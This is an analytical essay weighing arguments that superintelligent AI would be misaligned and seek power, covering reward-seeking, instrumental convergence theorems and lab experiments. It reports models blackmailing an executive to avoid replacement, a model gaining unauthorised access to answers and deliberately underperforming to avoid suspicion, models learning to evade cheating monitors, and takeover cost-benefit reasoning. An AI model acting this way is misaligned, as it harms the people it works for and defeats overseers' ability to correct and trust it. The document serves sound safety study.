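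Other critics accept that AI has aims in some sense but don't think they are the kind to worry about. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that people impose purposes on AI agents, whereas living things have their own. Heylighen (2026), in *Why LLMs are Not Sentient*, attributes the difference to self-maintenance. An organism dies unless it keeps feeding and repairing itself, so some states are good for it and others bad, and nothing similar is true of a language model. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers "nothing much". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

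These are good reasons to doubt that present AI has a survival instinct like an animal's. They don't refute premise 2, because a guided missile endangers its target despite having no metabolism or purpose of its own. Shea and Heylighen also limit their claims to current systems, and Shea sees "tiny hints" that AI could develop purposes of its own.

### How training produces a goal that nobody chose

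After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a grader, usually a program or another model, scores the attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make whatever led to a high score more likely.

The grader scores what the model does, not why it does it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses the term "cognitive pattern" for a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. For example, a cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it grab whatever looks like trash in the middle of its view. Patterns that contribute to high scores gain influence, whether or not the developers would approve of them.

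An AI can earn the same training score by learning any of several patterns. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" produced the same behavior. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Similarly, a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had partly learned to recognise which hospital took them.

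A more capable model may also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues call such a model a reward-seeker. It may care about approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to protect some other goal, since developers are likely to change a model that scores badly.

| What guides the model | The grader is accurate | The model could fool the grader | Nobody is grading, now or later |
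|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers intend | Does the task | Does the task | Does the task |
| Approval for its own sake | Does the task | Fools the grader | Hard to predict |
| Approval, to protect another goal | Does the task | Fools the grader if that scores better | Pursues the other goal |

Training with only accurate graders cannot distinguish these models, however long it continues, because all of them do the task. The model in the last row worries people most because it would behave well until good behavior stopped being useful to it.

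This shows that training could produce a goal nobody chose, but not how often it will. That depends on which patterns training favors. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training setups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

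Suppose a developer can run a million training attempts. If they are split evenly among ten kinds of task, a skill specific to one kind gets practice on 100,000 attempts, but if they are split among 10,000 kinds, it gets practice on only 100. A habit of asking what the grader wants can get practice on all million attempts however many kinds of task there are, so training may favor it over the task-specific skills even if it was rare to begin with.

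*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a toy model of this process, reaches the same result by assuming that reward-seeking gives some advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as specific skills do. The post also assumes that learning a specific skill doesn't help a reward-seeker, which its author admits is probably unrealistic. Variety also favors every widely useful habit, including good ones such as arithmetic (a commenter's example) and double-checking one's work. The author adds that a reward-seeker could behave well in a new situation if it asked itself what a good grader would reward there.

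### The arguments from intelligence and from evolution

Besides showing that training can go wrong, Yudkowsky and Soares have to answer the common hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would understand that killing everyone is wrong, and so wouldn't do it. They rely on what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. An AI might understand human values without sharing them, as a con artist understands what a victim cares about.

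The thesis is plausible, but it only concerns which combinations are possible. A book could contain any sequence of letters, yet most books make sense because somebody chose the words. In *The Problem*, an introduction to MIRI's views that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that a superintelligence is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". To support this claim, they need a reason to think developers will choose an AI's goals badly or be unable to choose them at all.

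Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution as an example of how training can produce goals that differ from what it selected for. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but it did not make them want descendants above everything else. It gave them a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, which led to descendants in the conditions of the time. Later, people became clever enough to invent calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a creature can look well adapted to its training while conditions stay the same, and still want something else that nobody could have predicted. The difference appears once the creature can create options that its training never included, and a superintelligence could create more of them than anyone.

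Unlike AI training, human evolution had no developers who could notice our ancestors' sweet tooth and change the selection to correct it. In an earlier paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich compared AI development to domestication, in which breeders deliberately select for docility. They were mainly answering a different evolutionary argument, that AI systems will compete and reproduce until selfish ones prevail, and the comparison works well against it. It works less well against Yudkowsky and Soares, because breeders also select on the behavior they see, and a dog that is gentle with the family may still kill sheep.

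Evolution also shaped human values much less directly than training shapes an AI's. A genome is far too small to specify what an adult knows and values, so it sets up some drives and the rest is learned. Training adjusts the model's numbers directly, using examples of the behavior developers want. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that learning within a human lifetime is therefore a better comparison for training than evolution is, and most children do grow up with values fairly close to those of the people around them. A defender can reply that evolution had already equipped children's brains for sympathy and shame, and that an AI has to get these from somewhere else.

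Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have made them want it. A language model already has a good idea of what its developers want before reinforcement learning begins, so training could motivate it to pursue that. People acquired the concept of genetic fitness long after their drives were in place, so the fact that they still use contraception is weaker counterevidence than it seems. However, the model also has a concept of what the grader will reward, and training could motivate it to pursue that instead.

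The analogy is good evidence that rewarding a behavior doesn't have to produce the corresponding desire, but it is too weak to show that a deadly mismatch is nearly certain. It is a single case, and humans have so far been very successful at what evolution selected for, with billions of people alive.

### How far the goals could miss

Even if training never produces exactly the intended goals, goals close to them might be harmless. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, examines this possibility in detail in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She presents her objections as gaps in the argument, some of which its defenders may be able to fill.

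The first gap is that a system can pursue a goal without being a *utility maximizer*, which always takes whichever action it expects to score highest on some fixed measure of outcomes. A utility maximizer has a reason to control anything that could affect the score, so even a harmless-sounding goal can be deadly. Grace imagines a series of thermostats. The simplest turns the heating on and off, a better one also opens the windows, and one near the far end builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. She thinks customers will mostly want something well short of the far end, just as employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

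One of her sketches of a safe future is out of date. In it, demand is mainly for systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. Companies now sell agents for whole projects, which is what the Remote Labor Index tests. Most of today's agents do fit another of her sketches, in which AI systems behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast but don't turn to nanotechnology, because such a person wouldn't. A defender of premise 2 can answer that the more an agent has to achieve without supervision, the more useful it is to train it to find methods nobody foresaw.

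Grace's second gap is that an AI's values could differ somewhat from ours and still be acceptable. People's values differ, and we don't usually think that the future is lost if somebody else's values shape it. So there must be a range of acceptable values, and the question is whether training produces values within that range. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because a future that lacked just one component, such as our dislike of boredom, might be worthless to us. Grace replies by comparing learning values with learning what faces look like. A face also stops looking normal without a nose, but AI systems that generate faces almost never leave it out. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but learning from a great deal of data produces smaller errors, spread over everything.

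But a face generator only has to produce typical faces. When researchers search for the image that a recognition program scores highest, they can get patterns that no person would take for the object. What a program has learned about an object can be accurate for ordinary images and badly wrong at the extremes, and a maximizer would go to the extremes. Whether small errors are fatal therefore depends on Grace's first gap. They may be fatal if the AI seeks the highest possible score on a slightly wrong measure, but probably aren't if it does roughly what a decent person would do in its position.

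She concedes an important exception if training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share our values. That system's real values could be almost anything, and more data wouldn't necessarily bring them closer to ours. The last row of the table describes this kind of model.

The third gap is that an AI might care only about the near future. A person who cares only about winning their current chess game has no reason to build up resources during it, and an AI that cares only about today's task has little reason to take over the world. Grace points out that even people rarely plan a century ahead, so companies may have little incentive to train AI that does. But companies do have an incentive to train AI for longer and longer projects, and nobody knows whether a model that learns to care about next year will also come to care about the more distant future.

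In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) criticises one of the central arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argues that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". If so, developers need the AI to behave well in situations where it could do enormous harm, but they don't have to get its whole personality right.

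That is an easier target, but developers find those situations the hardest to rehearse. They can't give a model a real opportunity to seize power and see whether it declines, and a capable model may recognise a fake one.

### Human data and repeated testing

People who are optimistic about alignment point out that a model's goals build on what it learned in pretraining. Before any reinforcement learning, human writing has already given it human concepts and the ability to imitate decent people. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics," in which a tendency that a model already shows often has more chances to earn reward than a rare one, and so tends to grow. If decent behavior is sufficiently more common than the alternatives at the start, reinforcement learning may strengthen it.

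Some experimental evidence supports shaping character in this way. OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The model improved on several alignment tests that were not part of the training. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced this result with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, which also became more robust when a prompt told it to play a hostile character. The effect was much weaker in the other open models they tried. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough and that newer models had less room to improve.

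Human writing also contains a lot of betrayal, including many stories about treacherous AI, so a model can learn bad characters from it as well as good ones. And the advantage that pretraining provides may not last if developers keep increasing the amount of reinforcement learning that follows.

Developers can also test a model, find where it misbehaves, and train it again. Engineers make most things safe this way, so it is probably the most natural reply to the whole argument, but a model can learn from the tests. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that if developers penalise the cheating that an automated monitor detects, the model may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor can't detect. Suppose a model has ten ways of cheating and the monitor can recognise nine. Training may eliminate all nine, and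 the monitor will then detect no cheating, even though the tenth way may have become more common because it is the only one that training still rewards.

Højmark and colleagues mention a real case in which Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It is somewhat reassuring that developers discovered this case, but we can't count any that went undiscovered.

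Hu and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. They let a model learn from the cheating a monitor detects, but confine those changes to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this could remove even the kinds of cheating the monitor missed. The models were small and the monitors simple, so nobody yet knows whether the method would work on the strongest systems. The result is still evidence against the idea that testing must lead models to hide bad behavior.

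### What laboratories have found

The best-known experiment on misaligned behavior is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025. It tested 16 models from several companies as email agents in a fictional firm. In one scenario, the agent read that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it. When the firm's new direction also conflicted with the agent's assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. With neither the replacement nor the conflict, the models almost never resorted to blackmail. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

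These results show that models from rival companies could choose a harmful means that nobody had asked for. They are weaker evidence about the goals that training produces, because in this version the prompt supplied the goal. The researchers had also arranged the story so that blackmail was nearly the only way out, and they knew of no such behavior in real use. It is also unclear how seriously the models took the story. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This difference is a reason to doubt that good behavior in tests will carry over to real use.

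In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, compared research of this kind with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers read human abilities into their animals and relied heavily on striking anecdotes. The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky seemed to make sentences in sign language, until his trainers studied the videotapes and found that he was largely copying their signs. Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of scheming AI repeat these mistakes, often lack proper control conditions, and have no clear theory of what scheming would be. Their criticism shows that a vivid transcript is poor evidence of a hidden goal, but it doesn't show that the models are safe.

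Højmark and colleagues designed their study to avoid some of these problems. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from earlier and later stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They made two versions of each copy by training it further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one version's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave each version coding tasks in which it had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the task.

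| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The comparison is much more informative than the 87% alone, because the later copy broke its promise about that often even before it saw any documents. That rate might have meant only that it was strongly inclined to finish the task. But it almost stopped breaking its promise after reading documents in which the grader preferred honesty but OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so it was following the grader rather than its developers.

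To check whether the later copy had simply absorbed the documents better, the researchers tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When two of the other three conflicted, training made little difference. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, extra training that rewarded cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

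This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about its grader than about its developers, but not that it always will. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. That is only modest evidence, because it was one small project and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, probably including how much reinforcement learning it had. The o3 copies also had no safety training, so the results don't show how the finished product would behave.

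Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took a different approach. They asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. To measure this, they gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose two ovens are set to 200 degrees. One always heats to 210, and the other heats to 190 half the time and 210 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first oven's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error due to variance the *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first oven and 1 for the second. An AI with a stable wrong goal should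 be more like the first oven.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts at the same task. The effect of size was less clear. In one family of models, larger versions were more consistent in their mistakes on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

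If that is right, it is good news for human survival, since an AI that contradicts itself from one attempt to the next would struggle to carry out a long plan against us. But error-incoherence is only the share of error that is random, and a small consistent error can matter more than a large random one. Suppose bias contributes 1 to a model's error and variance contributes 9, for an incoherence of 90%. If the developer averages nine independent attempts, the variance falls to 1 and the bias stays at 1. The system is now much more accurate, but half of its remaining error is consistent. Hägele and colleagues found that combining attempts reduced incoherence. Companies have a strong incentive to combine attempts, because customers pay for reliability.

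### From unintended goals to deadly ones

Experiments leave little doubt that models sometimes pursue goals nobody intended. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that a superintelligence would have goals incompatible with human survival. That follows only if an unintended goal survives safety training and any corrections developers make as models improve, is fairly stable, and would leave no room for people if a superintelligence pursued it as far as it could. The experiments mostly find habits that depend on context rather than stable goals. When a model breaks a promise in order to pass a coding test, that alone doesn't show that any of these conditions is met.

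Only some kinds of misalignment would lead a superintelligence to kill everyone, and nobody has shown that the misalignment in today's models is one of them. This distinction is easy to miss because "misaligned" describes both an AI that breaks promises and one that would destroy humanity. People can therefore move too quickly from evidence that today's models are misaligned to the conclusion that we are on course to die.

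The experiments are still evidence for premise 2, and we can weigh them as we did the theorems. Suppose a reader gives the premise a 30% chance. If reinforcement learning tends to produce dangerous goals, we should expect results like those of Højmark and colleagues. But we should also expect many of these results if safety training usually works, because these copies had not had safety training. The reader might judge the results one and a half times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. The odds then rise from 3:7 to 4.5:7, and the probability from 30% to about 39%. The ratio should be much higher if researchers found the same preference for the grader in finished models, on tasks with serious consequences, and it returned after they tried to train it away.

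*The Hot Mess of AI* shows that the models it tested often failed inconsistently. Critics would make the same mistake in reverse if they concluded from this that a superintelligence would have no stable goals, because Hägele and colleagues tested models that are far from superintelligent, on tasks much shorter than running a company or a war.

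## Test whether such an AI would seek power

Suppose training leaves a superintelligence with a goal that nobody intended and that has nothing to do with people, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible. Premise 3 is that the AI would seek power anyway, because power is useful for almost any goal. This thesis is called instrumental convergence, and its weakest version is much easier to defend than the version that implies a danger to humanity.

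### From useful to catastrophic

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro published an early version of this argument in 2008. According to the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, Omohundro expected an AI to want to survive, keep its present desires, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever its final goal. Bostrom's list of such goals also includes better technology. Later researchers grouped most of these goals under "power".

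Bostrom's definition of 2012, which Tarsney (2025) quotes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, has two parts. Bostrom first says that having such things would make an agent more likely to get what it wants, for many different goals and in many different situations. He then infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and adds a third:

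1. Goal Realization: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek power.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

Goal Realization is hard to deny. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. But Goal Pursuit doesn't follow. Gallow could do a lot with a billion dollars but isn't trying to become a billionaire, because that would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about things besides money. To get from Goal Pursuit to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, we would also need a reason to think that an AI would accept humanity's ruin in order to gain power.

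The claim that an AI "will have an incentive" to acquire resources makes the first of these gaps easy to miss, because it can mean either that the AI would benefit from having them or that it would be rational for it to go and get them. Defenders sometimes reply that the drawbacks of acquiring them would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a drawback is whatever the agent doesn't want, so we can't call the drawbacks small without assuming something about its desires. This is only partly right, because a more capable agent is less likely to fail, whatever it wants, and the risk of failure is one of the main reasons people don't try to seize power.

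### Two rooms

An agent has to enter one of two rooms and can't come back out. The small room leads only to outcome A, while the large room lets the agent choose between B, C and D. We know nothing about the agent's preferences, so we treat all 24 ways of ranking the four outcomes as equally likely. Each outcome comes first in six rankings, so the large room contains the agent's favorite outcome in 18 of the 24, or three quarters.

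If A means being switched off and the others are different ways of staying on, three-quarters of these random agents will avoid being switched off, even though none of them has a survival instinct. With a million outcomes in the large room, almost all the agents will stay on.

Suppose developers train agents to prefer A, and this works nine times out of ten. The remaining 10% prefer one of the other outcomes, so only they will enter the large room, although 18 of the 24 rankings favor it. Adding a million outcomes to the large room would not change that share unless it made the training less reliable. If developers instead reward agents for finishing projects, and agents can't finish any in the small room, nearly all of them may choose the large one.

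Gaining options can also have a cost. Suppose each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the agent, with all values equally likely, and entering the large room costs *c*. The probability that the large room is still the better choice is

P(large room) = 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4

| Cost of entering the large room | Three outcomes there | A million outcomes there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | Almost 100% |
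| 0.25 | 50% | About 75% |
| 0.5 | 27% | About 50% |

If leaving the small room subtracts 0.25 from the value of whatever outcome an agent reaches, a quarter of the agents stay there however many outcomes the large room has. These agents value A at more than 0.75, and even a perfect outcome in the large room would be worth only 0.75 to them after the subtraction.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

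The best-known theorems about power-seeking extend the room example to much more complicated environments. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A discount rate, γ, sets how much it cares about later rewards. At 0 it cares only about the next state, and near 1 it cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state *s* as

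POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the most reward, after discounting, that the agent can expect if it starts in *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can't change it. E means the average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state's power is therefore how well an agent that starts there could do on average, across many possible goals. In the room example, with values drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the small room has a power of 1/2 and the large room 3/4.

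Turner and colleagues then give "most goals" an exact meaning. They take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards, just as we went through the 24 rankings. Suppose one state offers everything that another does, once we relabel the states, and perhaps more. They prove that at least as many of the shuffled versions give the first state more power as give it less:

POWER(*s*, γ) ≥<sub>most</sub> POWER(*s*′, γ)

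A similar theorem applies to actions. If two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and one part contains a copy of the other, then going to the larger part is optimal for at least as many shuffled goals as going to the smaller part.

The shutdown result applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. For any one state in which such an agent could stay forever, most shuffled goals give it more reward for ending up somewhere else. Being switched off is such a state, because the agent can't leave it, so the agent will usually avoid being switched off. For example, Pac-Man should avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

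These results depend on the agent knowing which state it is in and acting optimally, and the result about shutdown also depends on it caring about the long run. In the main example of Turner and colleagues, an agent with γ = 0 has no tendency towards the side with more options if every state's reward comes from the same distribution. Even a far-sighted agent may not seek the most power available. In another of their examples, one path leads to three final outcomes and gives the agent more power, but a more direct path to only two of those outcomes is best for two-thirds of random goals.

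Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say that their theorems don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power, partly because trained systems are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli address this limitation by extending the results to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing a system's parameters can redirect it towards different outcomes. This is an improvement, but it doesn't establish which parameters training will produce.

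### Most goals and most AI systems

The usual mistake is to read a result about random goals as a forecast about trained systems. Even if most possible goals make it rational to avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that most AI systems will avoid it, because that depends on which systems developers make. Similarly, water covers about 70% of the Earth's surface, but very few airliners land in it because pilots choose where to land.

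Thorstad uses himself as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we shuffled the values he gives to these outcomes, he might prefer robbing her, and if we added blackmail and murder to the list, most of the shuffled versions would favor some crime. This doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Thorstad makes the same point about developers in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). We want to know what will happen given the choices they make, not what would happen if they used no judgment.

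The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favor going there. In the room example, we could divide A into ten outcomes that differ only in the color of a light on the switched-off machine. The large room would then be best in only 3 cases out of 13. A defender can fairly reply that a sensible agent wouldn't care about the light, but this reply uses information about what the agent values, which the theorems were supposed to work without.

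Defenders' best answer is that the theorems show how bad it would be for training to fail. In the room example, every agent whose training failed entered the large room. If developers miss their target and the result is more or less random, the AI will probably seek power. But training doesn't fail at random. The later copies of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied aimed for what their grader rewarded, which is a very particular goal. Counting other possible goals doesn't help us judge whether an AI with that goal would try to take control of its grader.

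Thorstad adds that an AI can be misaligned without being nearly this dangerous. For example, it might value people drinking green tea slightly more than its developers intended. For Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, it would have to place far too little value on avoiding human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed all its other values. He thinks such extreme failures are unlikely in systems that understand human morality as well as language models do. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked if it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

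This is weak evidence, since a model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it. The o3 copies often broke an explicit promise to be honest when their grader rewarded finishing the task. Thorstad's stronger point is that nobody has shown a trained system with goals extreme enough for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

### What random desires would imply

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires would be random, and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. In a single choice between two acts, the AI is as likely to prefer one as the other. In the room example, random agents favor the large room only because they get a second choice once they are inside. If a die picked the outcome there instead, they would choose each room half the time.

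With three or more acts, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. If the value of each outcome varies with standard deviation σ, and P(W) is the probability that an act leads to outcome W, then the act's expected value varies with standard deviation

σ × √(Σ P(W)²)

The standard deviation of an act's expected value is σ if the outcome is certain and about 0.71σ if the act is a fair coin toss between two outcomes. Averaging makes the coin toss less likely to be very good or very bad, so it is less likely to be the best of several acts. The bias can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, the one that leaves least to chance has a 38% chance of being chosen, and the others have 33% and 29%.

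In decisions where one choice leads to another, Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources, although any of these might give the AI more choices in a particular case. An AI may even have reason to avoid self-improvement. Bales and colleagues describe an argument by Peter Salib that an AI might face its own version of the alignment problem, because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successors, and so might avoid creating them.

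Gallow concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" the claim that catastrophe is the default. But Bales and colleagues point out that the negative results also assume random desires. A critic who cites them as evidence that trained systems won't seek power therefore makes the same mistake as the defenders, in the opposite direction.

### When power is worth the risk

Tarsney looks for what is true in the thesis while assuming less than Turner and colleagues do about rewards and the environment. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries available to it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The agent chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its preferences are drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences,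 and almost certainly makes the agent prefer some outcomes to others.

Let L(*i*) and L(*j*) be the lotteries available in two positions. Tarsney proves two main results:

- If L(*j*) ⊂ L(*i*), meaning that position *i* offers everything *j* does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose *i*.
- If L(*j*) lies inside L(*i*) without touching its edge, a random agent chooses *i* with probability 1.

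In the second case, the extra options extend in every direction, so the agent can do a little better whatever its goals are. It will also accept some risk to gain those options. At least the first result usually applies to survival, since a living agent could do nothing and get roughly the same outcome as if it were dead.

Real choices are rarely this simple, because gaining some options usually means losing others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents are more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest should choose the first position, where its chance of an outcome it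 likes is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest should choose the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't say which position gives more power in a useful sense without knowing something about the agent's goals.

These problems matter much less if the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every such agent would want this power, unless it already expects to do very well or would have to give up a lot to try. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to an AI, a failed one is worth 0, and leaving people in charge is worth *u*. If the AI has no objection to takeover as such, it will try when its chance of success is greater than *u*. An AI that expects 0.1 under human control will try if its chance is above 10%, while one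 that expects 0.9 will try only if its chance is above 90%.

Premise 3 is much more plausible if premise 4 is true, because an AI that could easily defeat humanity has more reason to try than one that would probably lose. Tarsney thinks that in a world of many powerful agents, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what an AI will do.

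### Modest and short-term aims

This argument might not apply to an AI with very modest goals. Gallow imagines one whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to develop advanced technology or hoard resources, since doing so would delay the milk.

The words "as soon as possible" matter because an AI that only wants to maximize the chance that you get the milk eventually may always be able to make that chance slightly higher. Suppose it is 99% sure of success under human control. It would gain from a takeover only if the takeover were more than 99% likely to work. That requirement protects us from a moderately capable AI but perhaps not from a superintelligence. A modest goal is therefore safer if the AI also dislikes delay, effort or interfering with people, or if it stops trying once the result is good enough.

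Short-term aims also help, as Grace pointed out, because power takes time to gain. But Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, warns that short-sightedness could make an AI more dangerous if it had power already. His model concerns a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and can take whatever people produce. If it takes everything, people produce less in the future, so it may do better to tax them. It prefers taxing to stealing when

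δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the AI gets by taking everything now, s is what it gets in each later period after that, T is what it gets in each period from taxing people instead, and δ is how much it values the next period compared with this one. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI will tax people if δ is at least 2/3, and take everything if it is less patient than that.

The inequality accounts for the possibility, which defenders often leave out, that a powerful agent may have a use for people. But it assumes people remain worth taxing. If machines could produce more with the same land and energy, a patient AI would have a reason to replace us. Even people who survived by paying such taxes would have lost their say over the future, so Thompson's better outcome could still be permanent disempowerment.

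Defenders can reply that developers won't keep AI modest or short-sighted, because customers pay for agents that can pursue long-term aims. Thompson explains that such agents are valuable because telling an AI what to do in every possible situation would take a great deal of work, so people prefer to give it a goal and let it find the means. Similarly, a lawyer tells a mechanic that the car is making an odd noise, without explaining how to fix it. Bales and colleagues report Carlsmith's argument that goal pursuit could also emerge without anyone intending it, if training rewards success at complex tasks. The engineer Eric Drexler disagrees, arguing that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind.

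The commercial argument is strong evidence that AI will work on longer projects, but a long project still has limits. An agent building a bridge over three years has reason to protect its budget and avoid being shut down before it finishes. It doesn't need to control the world, and its customer would be alarmed if it tried. An agent that must keep a company ahead of its rivals indefinitely is more worrying, because its task is never finished. Whether premise 3 holds may depend heavily on how many agents like this companies build and how firmly they limit what those agents may do.

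### From a tendency to a catastrophe

Even if AI agents tend to seek power, they don't necessarily seek power over us. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but each would give way if another asked for something else. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't give way. So the argument also requires that the AI's goals conflict with ours (premise 2) and that the AI would gain by overriding us instead of bargaining.

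The AI would then have to succeed in gaining power, and its success would have to be catastrophic. It could be catastrophic because people losing control is itself a catastrophe, because the AI uses its power for something that leaves no room for people, or because it harms people to stop them from interfering. Only some of these outcomes involve extinction.

Finally, developers would have to fail to remove the tendency before it mattered. Tarsney argues that if most possible goals favor power, we shouldn't be extremely confident, before deploying a new agent, that training has given it one of the exceptions. This is a good reason for caution, but he doesn't claim to know how hard the exceptions are to produce, and we can't work it out from the theorems. We need to see what trained agents do when they could gain access or resources that their developers didn't mean them to have.

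## Read one incident as evidence: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

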